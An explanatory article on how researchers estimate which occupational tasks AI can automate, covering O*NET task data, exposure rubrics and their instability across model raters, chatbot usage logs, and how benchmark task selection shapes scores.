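# Measuring which occupational tasks AI can automate, and why task scores do not settle the question for jobs

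## Occupations, jobs and tasks

Research on AI and work tries to establish how much of people's paid work AI systems could do instead. Most researchers take an occupation such as law or accountancy, list its tasks, estimate or test how well an AI system handles them, and add up the results. They usually report the total as a percentage of an occupation's work or of a country's jobs. How to interpret this percentage depends on a few ordinary words that have narrower meanings in this research than in conversation.

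An occupation is a category in official statistics, such as "lawyers", which includes public defenders, patent attorneys and the general counsel of an insurance company. A job is the set of tasks one person is responsible for in one organisation, together with the judgement, coordination and accountability that join them. A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as a contract clause or a reconciled bank statement. Two lawyers share an occupation and may do many of the same tasks, but hold very different jobs.

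### How O*NET describes an occupation

Researchers usually take their list of tasks from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It has 1,016 occupational titles and full data on 923 of them. Each profile covers skills, knowledge and working conditions, and lists the occupation's tasks in short sentences called task statements. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation. The August 2026 release has 18,838 of them, according to the documentation of the *Task Statements* file.

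Lawyers have 22. Five of them appear, with others, on the page for lawyers in O*NET's *Occupation keyword search*:

- "Analyze the probable outcomes of cases, using knowledge of legal precedents."
- "Examine legal data to determine advisability of defending or prosecuting lawsuit."
- "Prepare, draft, and review legal documents", with examples that run from wills to patent applications.
- "Gather evidence to formulate defense or to initiate legal actions", for instance by interviewing clients and witnesses.
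- "Supervise legal assistants."

Task statements such as "draft legal documents" and "supervise assistants" describe kinds of work and are too general to give a colleague as assignments. Drafting legal documents can mean writing a two-page will or a merger agreement, and supervising assistants may produce no document. To test an AI system on such a statement, an evaluator has to supply the client, the facts and the files.

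The statements come with ratings from a survey of people who work in the occupation. Respondents say whether each task is relevant to their job, how important it is from 1 to 5, and how often they do it, in seven steps from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". The *Data Dictionary* (2026) for the database defines a task as "core" if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and its average importance is 3.0 or higher. All other tasks are "supplemental". Lawyers rate interpreting laws, rulings and regulations for clients as their most important task, and 98% call it relevant, according to Singulariki, an independent site that republishes the data. Examining legal data before a lawsuit ranks tenth in importance, and 87% call it relevant.

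An average over an occupation can describe some of its jobs poorly. Selecting jurors, arguing motions and questioning witnesses are central to a trial lawyer's job, but release 29.1 of the database classed them as supplemental for lawyers, presumably because so many lawyers never try a case.

The ratings also have statistical limits. In one example from the dictionary, 61 shuttle drivers and chauffeurs reported how often they performed a certain task. About 83% answered "daily", but with so few respondents the 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 96%. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August update renewed task ratings for only 205 of the 911 occupations that have them. None of the three scales measures hours. A lawyer may answer email every day and write an appeal brief twice a year, yet spend more total time on the briefs.

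Each task statement belongs to a single occupation, so the statements alone can't be used to compare occupations. *A Database for a Changing Economy* (National Research Council, 2010) recounts that the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the database's predecessor, was criticised for the same problem. Analysts now link the statements to more general "detailed work activities", of which there were 2,087 in May 2026. These are grouped into 332 intermediate activities, which are in turn grouped into 41 general ones. For example, the lawyers' task of analysing probable outcomes falls under an activity about drawing implications from legal precedents, which also includes tasks of judges, arbitrators and judicial law clerks.

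Even when occupations are linked, a test result from one may not apply to another. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that compiling a table of figures from a set of reports may be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and that the standards for a good table differ between the two.

The number of tasks in an occupation also depends on who draws up the list. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the US bar examination, used 179 task statements to survey lawyers about their work. The Labor Department's database has 22. The survey listed researching case law and researching statutes separately. An AI system that could do all legal research and nothing else would therefore score a different share of tasks on each list, though its abilities and the lawyers' work would be the same.

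### From occupation codes to wages

The Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's common scheme for labour statistics, gives every occupation a number. The number for lawyers is 23-1011, where 23 stands for legal occupations, and O*NET adds two digits to make 23-1011.00. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and pay under the same numbers, so a researcher can link these figures to an occupation's tasks. Singulariki's *Lawyers* page reproduces the bureau's May 2024 figures of 747,750 lawyers and median annual pay of $151,160.

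*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses this link to estimate the economic weight of each occupation by multiplying employment by median pay. For lawyers the product is about $113 billion a year. Even if AI can do a third of lawyers' tasks, it does not follow that $38 billion of their work can be automated. That figure assumes every task takes the same amount of time, and the ratings do not support that assumption.

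The number of lawyers used in the calculation is also uncertain. The bureau's employment projections start from a higher figure, 864,800 in 2024, because they include self-employed people, such as partners in many law firms, whom the wage survey leaves out. Using that figure raises the product to about $131 billion.

### Why economists turned from occupations to tasks

Analysing work by task predates the current wave of AI. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) examined how computers had changed the demand for skills in the United States since 1960. They argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as calculation and record-keeping, and make people more productive in tasks that require problem-solving or complex communication. Most occupations include both kinds of task, so computers could change an occupation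 a great deal without eliminating it.

Their data supported this. In a 2001 draft, they attributed more than half of the computer-driven shift in labour demand to changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name. In the published version, they lowered this to almost half. A study that only counted the people in each occupation would have missed this part of the shift.

They classed legal writing as a non-routine task, where they expected computers to help lawyers rather than replace them. That was reasonable when programmers had to write out every rule. Researchers still analyze work by task, but because language models learn from examples, software is no longer limited to tasks with explicit rules.

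*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) went back to whole occupations. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then used these labels to train a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples and returns a probability. Its inputs were nine O*NET measures of things they thought were hard for computers, such as originality, negotiation and finger dexterity. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. Those above 70% counted as high-risk and made up about 47% of US employment. Lawyers came out as low-risk and paralegals as high-risk. The paper gave only a loose time horizon, ["over the next decade or two"]().

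Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people in the same occupation do different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of computerisation, yet only 24% of those clerks had jobs that involved neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Using an OECD survey in which workers report what they do, Arntz and colleagues estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities related to the tasks of individual American workers, then used that relationship to calculate a probability for each worker in 21 countries. On average, 9% of jobs had a probability above 70%, the same share as in the United States. The share ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

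The gap between 47% and 9% comes mostly from the unit of analysis, not from a disagreement about technology. Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's own probabilities, so their lower figure is not an independent check on what computers can do. The 70% threshold also matters a lot, because once a model allows for the variety of tasks within an occupation, many workers in "high-risk" occupations get somewhat lower probabilities and drop out of the count. A later OECD working paper, which like the earlier studies did not test machines on tasks, also found many jobs just below the threshold. It put 14% of jobs across 32 countries at 70% or above and another 32% between 50% and 70%, according to a news summary that the Center for Jobs reposted.

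Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, dispute an assumption they find throughout this literature, that automation removes tasks one at a time and leaves the rest of the occupation intact. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, may also take over the coordination between tasks. They imagine agents that close a company's monthly books at 80% of a bookkeeper's quality, with one human reviewer catching the errors of fifty agents. The company would then have little reason to keep its bookkeepers for the remaining 20%.

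The example is hypothetical, and the risk scores come from a formula that combines task ratings, published test results and assumed rates of adoption. Still, the dispute depends on who would do the leftover tasks. The job survives if they need someone who does the full job, but it may not if a small team can take them over for many workers at once.

### Exposure, capability, use, automation and job loss

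Public discussion often treats five different findings as one. The table separates them, with the drafting of a lease as the example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A rater's judgement, from the description of a task, of how far AI could help with it or speed it up | A rater decides that a language model could halve the time it takes to draft a lease |
| Tested capability | The grade an AI system earns when it attempts the task | A model drafts a lease from a set of facts, and property lawyers mark it |
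| Actual use | People turning to AI for the task in their work | Lawyers at a firm ask a model for first drafts |
| Automation of a task | AI does the task and people stop doing it | The firm issues standard leases that no lawyer drafted |
| Loss of a job | An employer cuts a position or leaves it empty | The firm employs fewer property lawyers |

A model's ability to do a task does not guarantee that people will use it, that its use will automate the task, or that automation will reduce jobs. A model may draft leases well at a firm whose confidentiality rules forbid lawyers to use it. Lawyers may use it every day but rewrite each clause, so the task is still theirs. A firm may automate its standard leases and keep all its lawyers, because cheaper leases bring in more clients or the lawyers spend the time saved on negotiations. An employer who expects AI to do the work may also cut positions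 before anyone has shown that it can.

Singulariki's compilation of exposure studies places lawyers at the 75th percentile of US occupations for AI exposure, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that their number would grow by 4.1% from 2024 to 2034. The bureau has since issued projections for 2025 to 2035. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the percentile describes how exposed lawyers' work is to AI and the projection is a forecast of employment.

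The older estimates need the same care, because neither is a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne's 47% is a judgement about what computers might become able to do, so it is closest to a measure of exposure. ZEW, the German research institute where Arntz and colleagues worked, called the jobs in their 9% estimate "technically automatable" when it announced the figure.

### How a claim about automation is built

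Suppose a headline reports that AI can do 40% of a lawyer's work. To get that figure, researchers first listed the tasks of lawyers, perhaps from the 22 statements in O*NET. They chose some of them, probably those that end in a document, and turned each into an assignment with facts and files. They then ran an AI system on the assignments with certain tools and a time limit. Graders compared each work product, meaning the memo, spreadsheet or other output that the next person will use, with a standard or with a professional's version. The researchers added up the grades, and somebody drew a conclusion about lawyers. Hua and colleagues, borrowing from the theory of educational testing, treat this as a series of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. A reliable grade is good evidence about the part of the work product that the grader checked. It is not evidence about the tasks that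 nobody chose, and a set of assignments named after a whole profession may cover only a small fraction of its work.

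## Exposure scores and counts of AI use

In one of the best-known studies of how much work AI could affect, raters read O*NET task descriptions and judged whether a language model would speed up the work. The study did not run an AI system on any of the tasks. Newer studies count how often people bring each kind of task to a chatbot. Both methods cover nearly every occupation at low cost, which no test of finished work has managed, but neither involves checking a finished memo or spreadsheet.

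### The 2023 rubric

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked raters whether access to a large language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for each task by at least half with no loss of quality. Quality counted as equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that the worker had used a model. Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop, and a model that could take in up to 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and the rubric referred to the company's most powerful model at the time.

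The researchers call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it because raters could interpret it easily. In their own trial labelling, it closely matched whether a model could do the core of a task. Raters then gave each task one of four labels.

| Label | The rater's judgement | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model would not halve the time, or the work would get worse | Repairing faulty products found in an inspection |
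| E1 | A chat window alone would halve the time | Translating a text or editing it to a specification |
| E2 | The model alone would not halve the time, but software that someone could build on it would | Summarising all earlier cases in an area of law for a research memo |
| E3 | Halving the time depends on reading or making images | Reading text from a PDF |

E2 is a generous label because a rater only needs to find the extra software "easy to imagine". The rubric gives E2 to negotiating contracts because each side could write down its position and a model could resolve the dispute, although many people would have to agree to work that way. It also gives E2 to allergists' prescriptions, although a doctor must still make the final decision. Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 in all their analyses.

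The researchers collected two sets of ratings, one from people and one from an early version of GPT-4. For the human set, the researchers labelled the clearly physical activities themselves, and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labelled the rest. These people mostly rated general "detailed work activities", usually without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, the activity of carrying out financial transactions covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter and an online merchant who emails confirmations. GPT-4 rated every task within its occupation, using a rubric that the researchers had reworded to bring the model's answers closer to a sample of human labels.

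The human and GPT-4 labels agreed on whether a task deserved E1 80.8% of the time. Because each set gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks, they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. The correlation between the two sets was 0.22 for E1 and 0.65 for whether a task was exposed at all. Humans and GPT-4 therefore had similar views of which tasks a model could help with, but agreed much less on which ones a plain chatbot could help people finish in half the time.

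### From labels to an occupation's score

Three formulas turn the labels into a score for an occupation. E1 and E2 here stand for the share of the occupation's tasks with each label, and E2 includes E3:

- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

Alpha counts only the tasks the model could do by itself. Zeta also counts every task that future software might make possible, and beta gives those additional tasks half weight to allow for the investment the software would need. The main occupation averages give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.

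Take an invented occupation, the exhibition coordinator at a museum, with six core tasks and four supplemental ones.

| Task | Type | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write wall texts | Core | 2 | E1 |
| Translate object labels | Supplemental | 1 | E1 |
| Answer lenders' questions from the museum's records | Core | 2 | E2 |
| Summarise long reports on the condition of objects | Core | 2 | E2 |
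| Negotiate loan terms | Core | 2 | E2 |
| Read figures from scanned delivery notes | Supplemental | 1 | E3 |
| Supervise the hanging of pictures | Core | 2 | E0 |
| Inspect objects on arrival | Core | 2 | E0 |
| Show donors around the exhibition | Supplemental | 1 | E0 |
| Train volunteers in the galleries | Supplemental | 1 | E0 |

The weights add up to 16. E1 tasks account for 3 of them and E2 and E3 tasks for 7, which gives:

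- α = 3 / 16 = 0.19
- β = (3 + 0.5 × 7) / 16 = 0.41
- ζ = (3 + 7) / 16 = 0.63

The coordinator's alpha of 0.19 means that tasks making up about a fifth of the weighted list could be done at least twice as fast with AI. If the weights matched working hours, which nobody has checked, halving the time for those tasks would free about 9% of the week. Beta is harder to interpret because it combines a count of tasks with a discount for software that may not exist. None of these numbers is the share of the coordinator's job that AI could take over.

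The discount greatly affects the paper's headline result. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least 50%. Both figures use beta, which counts each E2 task as half a task. An occupation can therefore reach the 50% threshold because all of its tasks are E2. With the human ratings, the share of workers in occupations that are more than half exposed is 3% if only tasks exposed to the model alone count, and as high as 49% if tasks that need added software get full credit.

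The paper does not forecast when anyone would adopt the technology, and its definition of exposure covers both helping workers and replacing them. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Exposure Scores* that later studies that reuse the scores, including some from 2026, often omit these limits.

### The same rubric with newer raters

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure differed between raters by a factor of 3.6, and agreement fell as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the average occupation had 14% of its tasks exposed with one rater and 51% with another. The share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked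 them much lower. The models were similarly split on advertising managers and chief executives.

The task descriptions were identical, so differences in the work cannot explain a spread that wide. Part of it may come from the rubric. Eloundou and colleagues had tuned the prompt to GPT-4 and reported that its labels changed with the wording, the order of the prompt and the choice of examples. Yin and colleagues also object that the method is circular, because it uses a language model to estimate what language models can do. They advise researchers to report results from several raters. In their own analysis, the choice of rater also changed the estimated effect of AI on employment.

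Lund and colleagues report that the models disagreed most about supervisory roles and occupations that combine mental and physical work, and agreed more on purely physical and purely linguistic work. A supervisor's task statement may describe a schedule or a performance review, but much of the work is dealing with the people involved, and a rater has to guess how much time each part takes.

Newer raters sometimes agree more closely than this. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) measures exposure to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It used Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 to score 17,951 pairs of occupations and tasks with a different rubric. Their average scores for occupations were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100, and the occupation scores correlated at about 0.97. This rubric first removes physical tasks, so raters settle the easiest question before making finer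 judgments.

The new scores correlated with the 2023 beta at 0.91 to 0.92, but at only 0.38 to 0.43 among tasks that passed the gate. Some of the drop is natural, because the two rubrics measure different things. But a high correlation between two indices can rest largely on both giving low scores to roofers and dishwashers, so it is weak evidence that they would rank accountants and lawyers the same way.

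### Finding the bottleneck in a task

Raters who see only a one-line task statement may focus on the part that AI does well. The coordinator inspects arriving objects and then writes a report, which a model can draft quickly. Suppose that writing takes a fifth of the time, and unpacking and examining the objects takes the rest. Even if AI eliminated the writing time, the task would be only 20% shorter and would fail the 50% test.

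*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) builds this reasoning into an open index that can be re-estimated as AI changes. Seven open-weight models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. Each model must split a task into two to five subtasks, identify the one that takes the most time, and label the whole task based on that subtask. The models also receive up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, along with survey data on working conditions in the occupation, such as how often people talk face to face.

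The rubric describes a 2026 system, an agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software with the worker's permission but has no custom connection to a company's internal systems. This changes some labels. The coordinator's long condition reports were labeled E2 in 2023 because they exceeded 2,000 words, but a current model can read them without extra software. Moving that task to E1 raises the occupation's alpha from 0.19 to 0.31 and its beta from 0.41 to 0.47.

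Scores for real occupations changed in both directions. When the researchers adjusted the index to match observed use of Claude, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and that for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. In a forerunner of the index, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), evidence also lowered the scores of data entry keyers and software testers but did not lower those of market research analysts.

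The newer models labeled tasks E1 about as often as GPT-4 had in 2023, or more often. They labeled far fewer tasks E2 or E3, between 12% and 24% compared with GPT-4's 41.4%. How the two sets of ratings compare therefore depends on how much E2 and E3 count toward the score. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for E2 and E3 | 2023 GPT-4 ratings | Open index, plain average | Open index, adjusted to Claude use |
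|---|---|---|---|
| None (alpha) | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half (beta) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full (zeta) | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With no credit, both versions of the new index count more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings do, and with full credit both count fewer. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can determine the right amount of credit, because it depends on how much someone wants to count software that does not yet exist. A planner deciding whom to retrain might reasonably choose more credit than an economist describing this year's work.

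Supplying the models with the passages, the survey data and the subtask instructions cut the number of workers counted as exposed under the plain average from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, but did little to improve the ranking of tasks. The researchers added or removed all three together, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the bottleneck step. The models also inferred the bottleneck from text, and nobody timed the work.

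The adjustment to Claude use gave just over half the weight to the most cautious of the seven models, because more than nine in ten tasks in the target had no recorded use. It also shifted exposure towards better-paid work. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 4.7% under the 2023 ratings to 0.5% under the adjusted index. Among the highest-paid fifth, it rose from 34.2% to 38.4%.

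All these ratings assume an American workplace. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to rate 18,797 tasks separately for 124 economies, covering machinery and rule-based software as well as AI. The exposed share ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of task-country pairs were exposed under the US rating but not under the local one. In 11 of 12 countries, the local ratings predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed industry scores did.

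### Counting conversations

A usage count records people's actual use of AI rather than its potential to help. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) used public data, so their procedure is easy to follow. They started with about 3.2 million exchanges between versions of ChatGPT and people who had received free access. They kept the 1.67 million unique chats in English, and a language model classified 789,768 of these as work-related.

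The model then condensed each chat into a single request. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, found the three O*NET task statements nearest to each request. Another model discarded matches that did not share the request's core skill. This left 668,380 chats with at least one matching task, and each added to the scores of the occupations that its matching tasks belong to.

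This procedure does not identify the user's occupation, so a tenant who asks for help with a lease can add to the count for lawyers. The open index showed surprisingly heavy use in protective services, a group that includes police officers and guards. Somerstep and colleagues trace this to translation requests, which matched a task listed in that group.

The Anthropic Economic Index applies the same idea to conversations with Claude. The Decoder reported that in a sample of one million conversations from February 2026, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai, down from 24% three months earlier. It also reported that coding was the largest use, at 35%. The rate at which people collaborated with Claude instead of delegating to it rose slightly, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic began sampling more often and separated chat and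 Cowork from API traffic, so changes between the two reports may partly reflect the new method.

Microsoft's *Working with AI*, by Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), draws on conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. Somerstep and colleagues point out that the study matches these conversations to O*NET's intermediate activities, not to individual tasks. One conversation can therefore count towards every occupation that shares the activity, so the results are less informative about how any one occupation uses AI.

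In the open-source index, 0.4% of occupations showed AI use for at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's first index. The open-source sample is smaller, includes models as old as GPT-3.5 and needed a lower threshold for counting AI as used for a task, so the gap is weak evidence of any change over time.

### Comparing use with exposure ratings

In a March 2026 paper for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory compared Claude use with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Of the tasks that appeared in four editions of the index, 97% had been rated E1 or E2. Tasks rated E1 accounted for 68% of all use, and tasks rated E0 for 3%.

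This supports the ratings less than it seems to, because GPT-4 had given one of those two labels to about 55% of all tasks. In a harder test, Mouchel and colleagues took only tasks that the 2023 ratings treated as feasible and measured how often a task with recorded Claude use had a higher rating than one without. The result was 0.543 for the 2023 ratings and between 0.642 and 0.670 for Mouchel and colleagues' own ratings, where guessing would give 0.5. The 2023 scores separate desk work from manual work but are little help in identifying which desk tasks people bring to Claude.

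Massenkoff and McCrory also built a combined measure, "observed exposure". A task scores zero if it has fewer than 100 recorded uses or if its 2023 rating was E0. Other tasks score from 0.5 to 1, with higher scores when people delegate the task than when they work on it with Claude. A task that GPT-4 judged impossible in 2023 therefore stays at zero however often people now use Claude for it.

People also use AI for tasks where it cannot halve the time required. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use in Mouchel and colleagues' sample, 304 had a rating of E0 in the adjusted index. Most of these included some drafting or documentation, but other work limited how quickly the task could be done. For example, a nurse may use a chatbot for notes but spend the shift with patients. The rating and the usage record can both be right, because the rating concerns the time for the whole task and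 a conversation may concern only a small part of it.

### Whose work the logs record

A company's logs cover its customers, who are not a representative sample of the workforce, and collecting more conversations from the same customers does not correct this. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones, but 3.4% of US jobs. Food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs. Prices, product launches and company contracts all affect who uses a platform, so a score built on its logs can change when the customers change, even if the work stays the same.

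Yin and Ogut propose dividing each occupation's score by its over-representation on the platform. For computer occupations on the consumer service, that means dividing by about nine (32 / 3.4). The correction adjusts for which occupations appear in the logs, but not for which of their tasks appear, and no representative survey records how workers divide their time between O*NET tasks. When Yin and Ogut used a platform-weighted ranking to distribute a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund, 39% of the money went to occupations that did not count as exposed under a workforce-weighted ranking. The correction also weakened the estimated relationship between exposure and employment, by 42% for Copilot, whose users are closer to the general workforce, and by 93% for Claude.

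### Missing use and unsuccessful use

A task can be absent from the logs even if AI can do it. In the 2023 ratings, authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies is a fully exposed task. Anthropic had seen no one use Claude for it, but considers the rating correct in principle. The company says such gaps can arise because of legal constraints, the need for particular software or the requirement that a person verify each step.

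Exposure scores and counts of AI use can differ widely, as they do for legal work. Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index gives legal occupations an average exposure of 0.60, compared with 0.49 in the 2023 ratings. Yet Somerstep and colleagues found less use in legal services than in any other white-collar field, and Anthropic's first index also showed low legal use. Many lawyers may use specialised legal products, whose conversations don't appear in a general chatbot's logs. We therefore can't tell from a low count whether lawyers are using other products or the model writes bad contracts.

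Heavy use does not show that AI does the work well either. A conversation may be an experiment, or it may produce a first draft that the user throws away. A user may also try the same task several times because earlier attempts failed, and each attempt raises the count.

Anthropic has tried to add a measure of success by having Claude answer the same questions about every conversation in a sample. The January 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index* covers conversations from November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude completed 66% of college-level tasks successfully, and success fell as the time a person would need for the task increased. Anthropic then weighted each occupation's task coverage by success and by the importance of the task, which comes closer to measuring ability than a plain count does.

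But a model made these judgements from the conversation alone, which would not show whether a client accepted the memo or whether the spreadsheet had an error that surfaced a week later. The sample also includes only tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, so it leaves out tasks they had given up on.

Somerstep and colleagues also ran a model, Kimi-k2.5, on almost 5,000 invented workplace scenarios in nine occupations that appear often in their index. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for completing the workflow but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. The same model had written the scenarios and simulated the tools, so these figures are a rough guide at best. They do show that a system can follow the right sequence of steps and still get the details wrong, which would not show up in an exposure rating or a count of conversations.

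## Choosing which tasks to test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a method of grading, and it can include only a small selection of people's work assignments. If researchers drew assignments at random from everything lawyers do in a year, a model's average score would estimate its performance on legal work. For all the benchmarks in this section, researchers instead picked tasks by a rule, so a score describes performance on tasks that fit the rule.

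The choice of tasks can change a score substantially. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts its public tasks into three groups. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex fully completed 38.1% of a group that agents could already partly do, 22.7% of a group with one task from each of 55 fields, and none of the hardest group. Its overall pass rate of 24.0% was the best at launch, but a different mix of the same tasks would have made it much higher or lower.

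### What existing benchmarks cover

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks in total, to the work Americans do across 1,016 occupations. They used O*NET to classify work in two ways. The first divides it by domain, into 23 job families and the occupations and tasks within them. The second divides it by skill, into 41 general activities such as getting information. They then gave GPT-5 the instructions for each benchmark task along with one of the classifications, and had it list every category the task belonged to.

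Many benchmarks contain thousands of nearly identical tasks, so the researchers took tasks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little coverage. This left 10,288 tasks to map. GPT-5 gave no usable answer for 8.8% of them on the domain map and 4.5% on the skill map.

The paper gives two accounts of how people checked the results. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 random tasks and agreed with the model 90.9% of the time on domains and 89.3% on skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. Most disagreements came from vague instructions, such as "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing. An error rate of nearly 10% is low enough to show which domain dominates, but it makes very small shares uncertain.

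Benchmarks over-represent computing and mathematics. They test it far more than any other field, but Wang and colleagues put it at only 7.6% of employment, and Yin and Ogut put it at 3.4% of US jobs. The estimates may differ because Wang and colleagues weight some of their employment figures by how much of the work is digital.

Management accounts for 1.4% of the mapped examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7% and legal work for 0.3%. These are percentages of 19,179 examples across all 43 benchmarks, so legal work has about 58. The total presumably counts a task once for each domain it belongs to.

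Wang and colleagues call this a missed opportunity because they classify 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks as digital. But those shares come from a language model that had to label each task description either digital or physical. Much of a manager's work is dealing with people, which fits neither label, so the 88% figure probably overstates how much of management a computer-based test could capture.

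Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain map, or 13 of the 23 job families, and 85.4% of the skill map. A benchmark's size has little to do with its coverage. GDPval covers 11 job families with 220 tasks, while WebShop covers two with 12,251 online shopping tasks. The benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and rarely require an agent to deal with other people. Outside computing, business and office work, they contain few tasks of more than about six steps.

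The researchers' explanation is that developers prefer fields where they can easily write the instructions and check the answer. They can check a program by running tests, but it may take a year to learn whether a manager's decision to reorganise a department was right.

### The selection rules in use

Some benchmark makers choose tasks by economic value. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), GDPval draws on 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects. Other benchmark makers start from a few professions. For example, investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026). Both approaches favour well-paid work that produces a file.

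Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose tasks for *JobBench* that workers want to hand over to AI. They used WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like AI to take over each O*NET task in their occupation. The researchers kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total US wages and selected 35. They then wrote 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set.

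This rule changes the test even within one occupation. Reporters most wanted help checking reference materials. In one GDPval task, the AI edits a story using a prepared packet of sources. The corresponding JobBench task requires the AI to compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance and identify the communities at risk.

Li and colleagues also tested each candidate task on several agents and kept it only if the agents' attempts together satisfied more than 90% of the rubrics. JobBench therefore excludes work that is entirely beyond current systems, and a low score mostly means that an agent failed at things that it or another agent had managed in another attempt.

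They present the benchmark as a measure of how AI can enhance work instead of replacing workers, but the selection rule can't guarantee that. A reporter may be glad to have AI check sources, and the newspaper may then hire fewer reporters.

In the May 2026 paper, the best score on the harder set was 45.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In July, Meta announced that its Muse Spark 1.1 had taken the lead, according to ACTION, a research institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

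Agents' Last Exam aims to cover a broad range of computer-based work. According to Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund it, the project started with the 867 detailed occupations in the federal classification, grouped those with similar computer-based work, and left out sectors whose core work is not digital. This produced 55 fields in 13 industry groups. A language model then sorted the contents of 16 earlier benchmarks into these fields, and none of the contents fell into 13 of them.

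A benchmark's coverage depends on how work is classified. GDPval covers 16 of the 55 fields in Agents' Last Exam (29%) but 11 of Wang and colleagues' 23 job families (48%). Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 fields because its makers defined them first and then wrote tasks for each one.

Coverage of a field can also be thin. Sun and colleagues accept only tasks with a checkable result. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Copying a game requires much less invention than designing one. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 19 tasks each in business, computing and health in the current version, but only two in law. One of the site's sample tasks is to calculate legal fees from a billing register, which is far from the core of a lawyer's work.

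In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led this version with a pass rate of 45.9%. The match with the JobBench figure is a coincidence, because Agents' Last Exam counts only fully completed tasks, while JobBench gives partial credit. With partial credit, Carbon scored 77.4% on Agents' Last Exam.

The public task list also changed between versions, from 147 tasks to 122. On the earlier list, which Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page preserves, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. On the new list, they scored 43.4% and 42.6%. The models and scaffolds had the same names both times, so most of the gain probably comes from the change of tasks.

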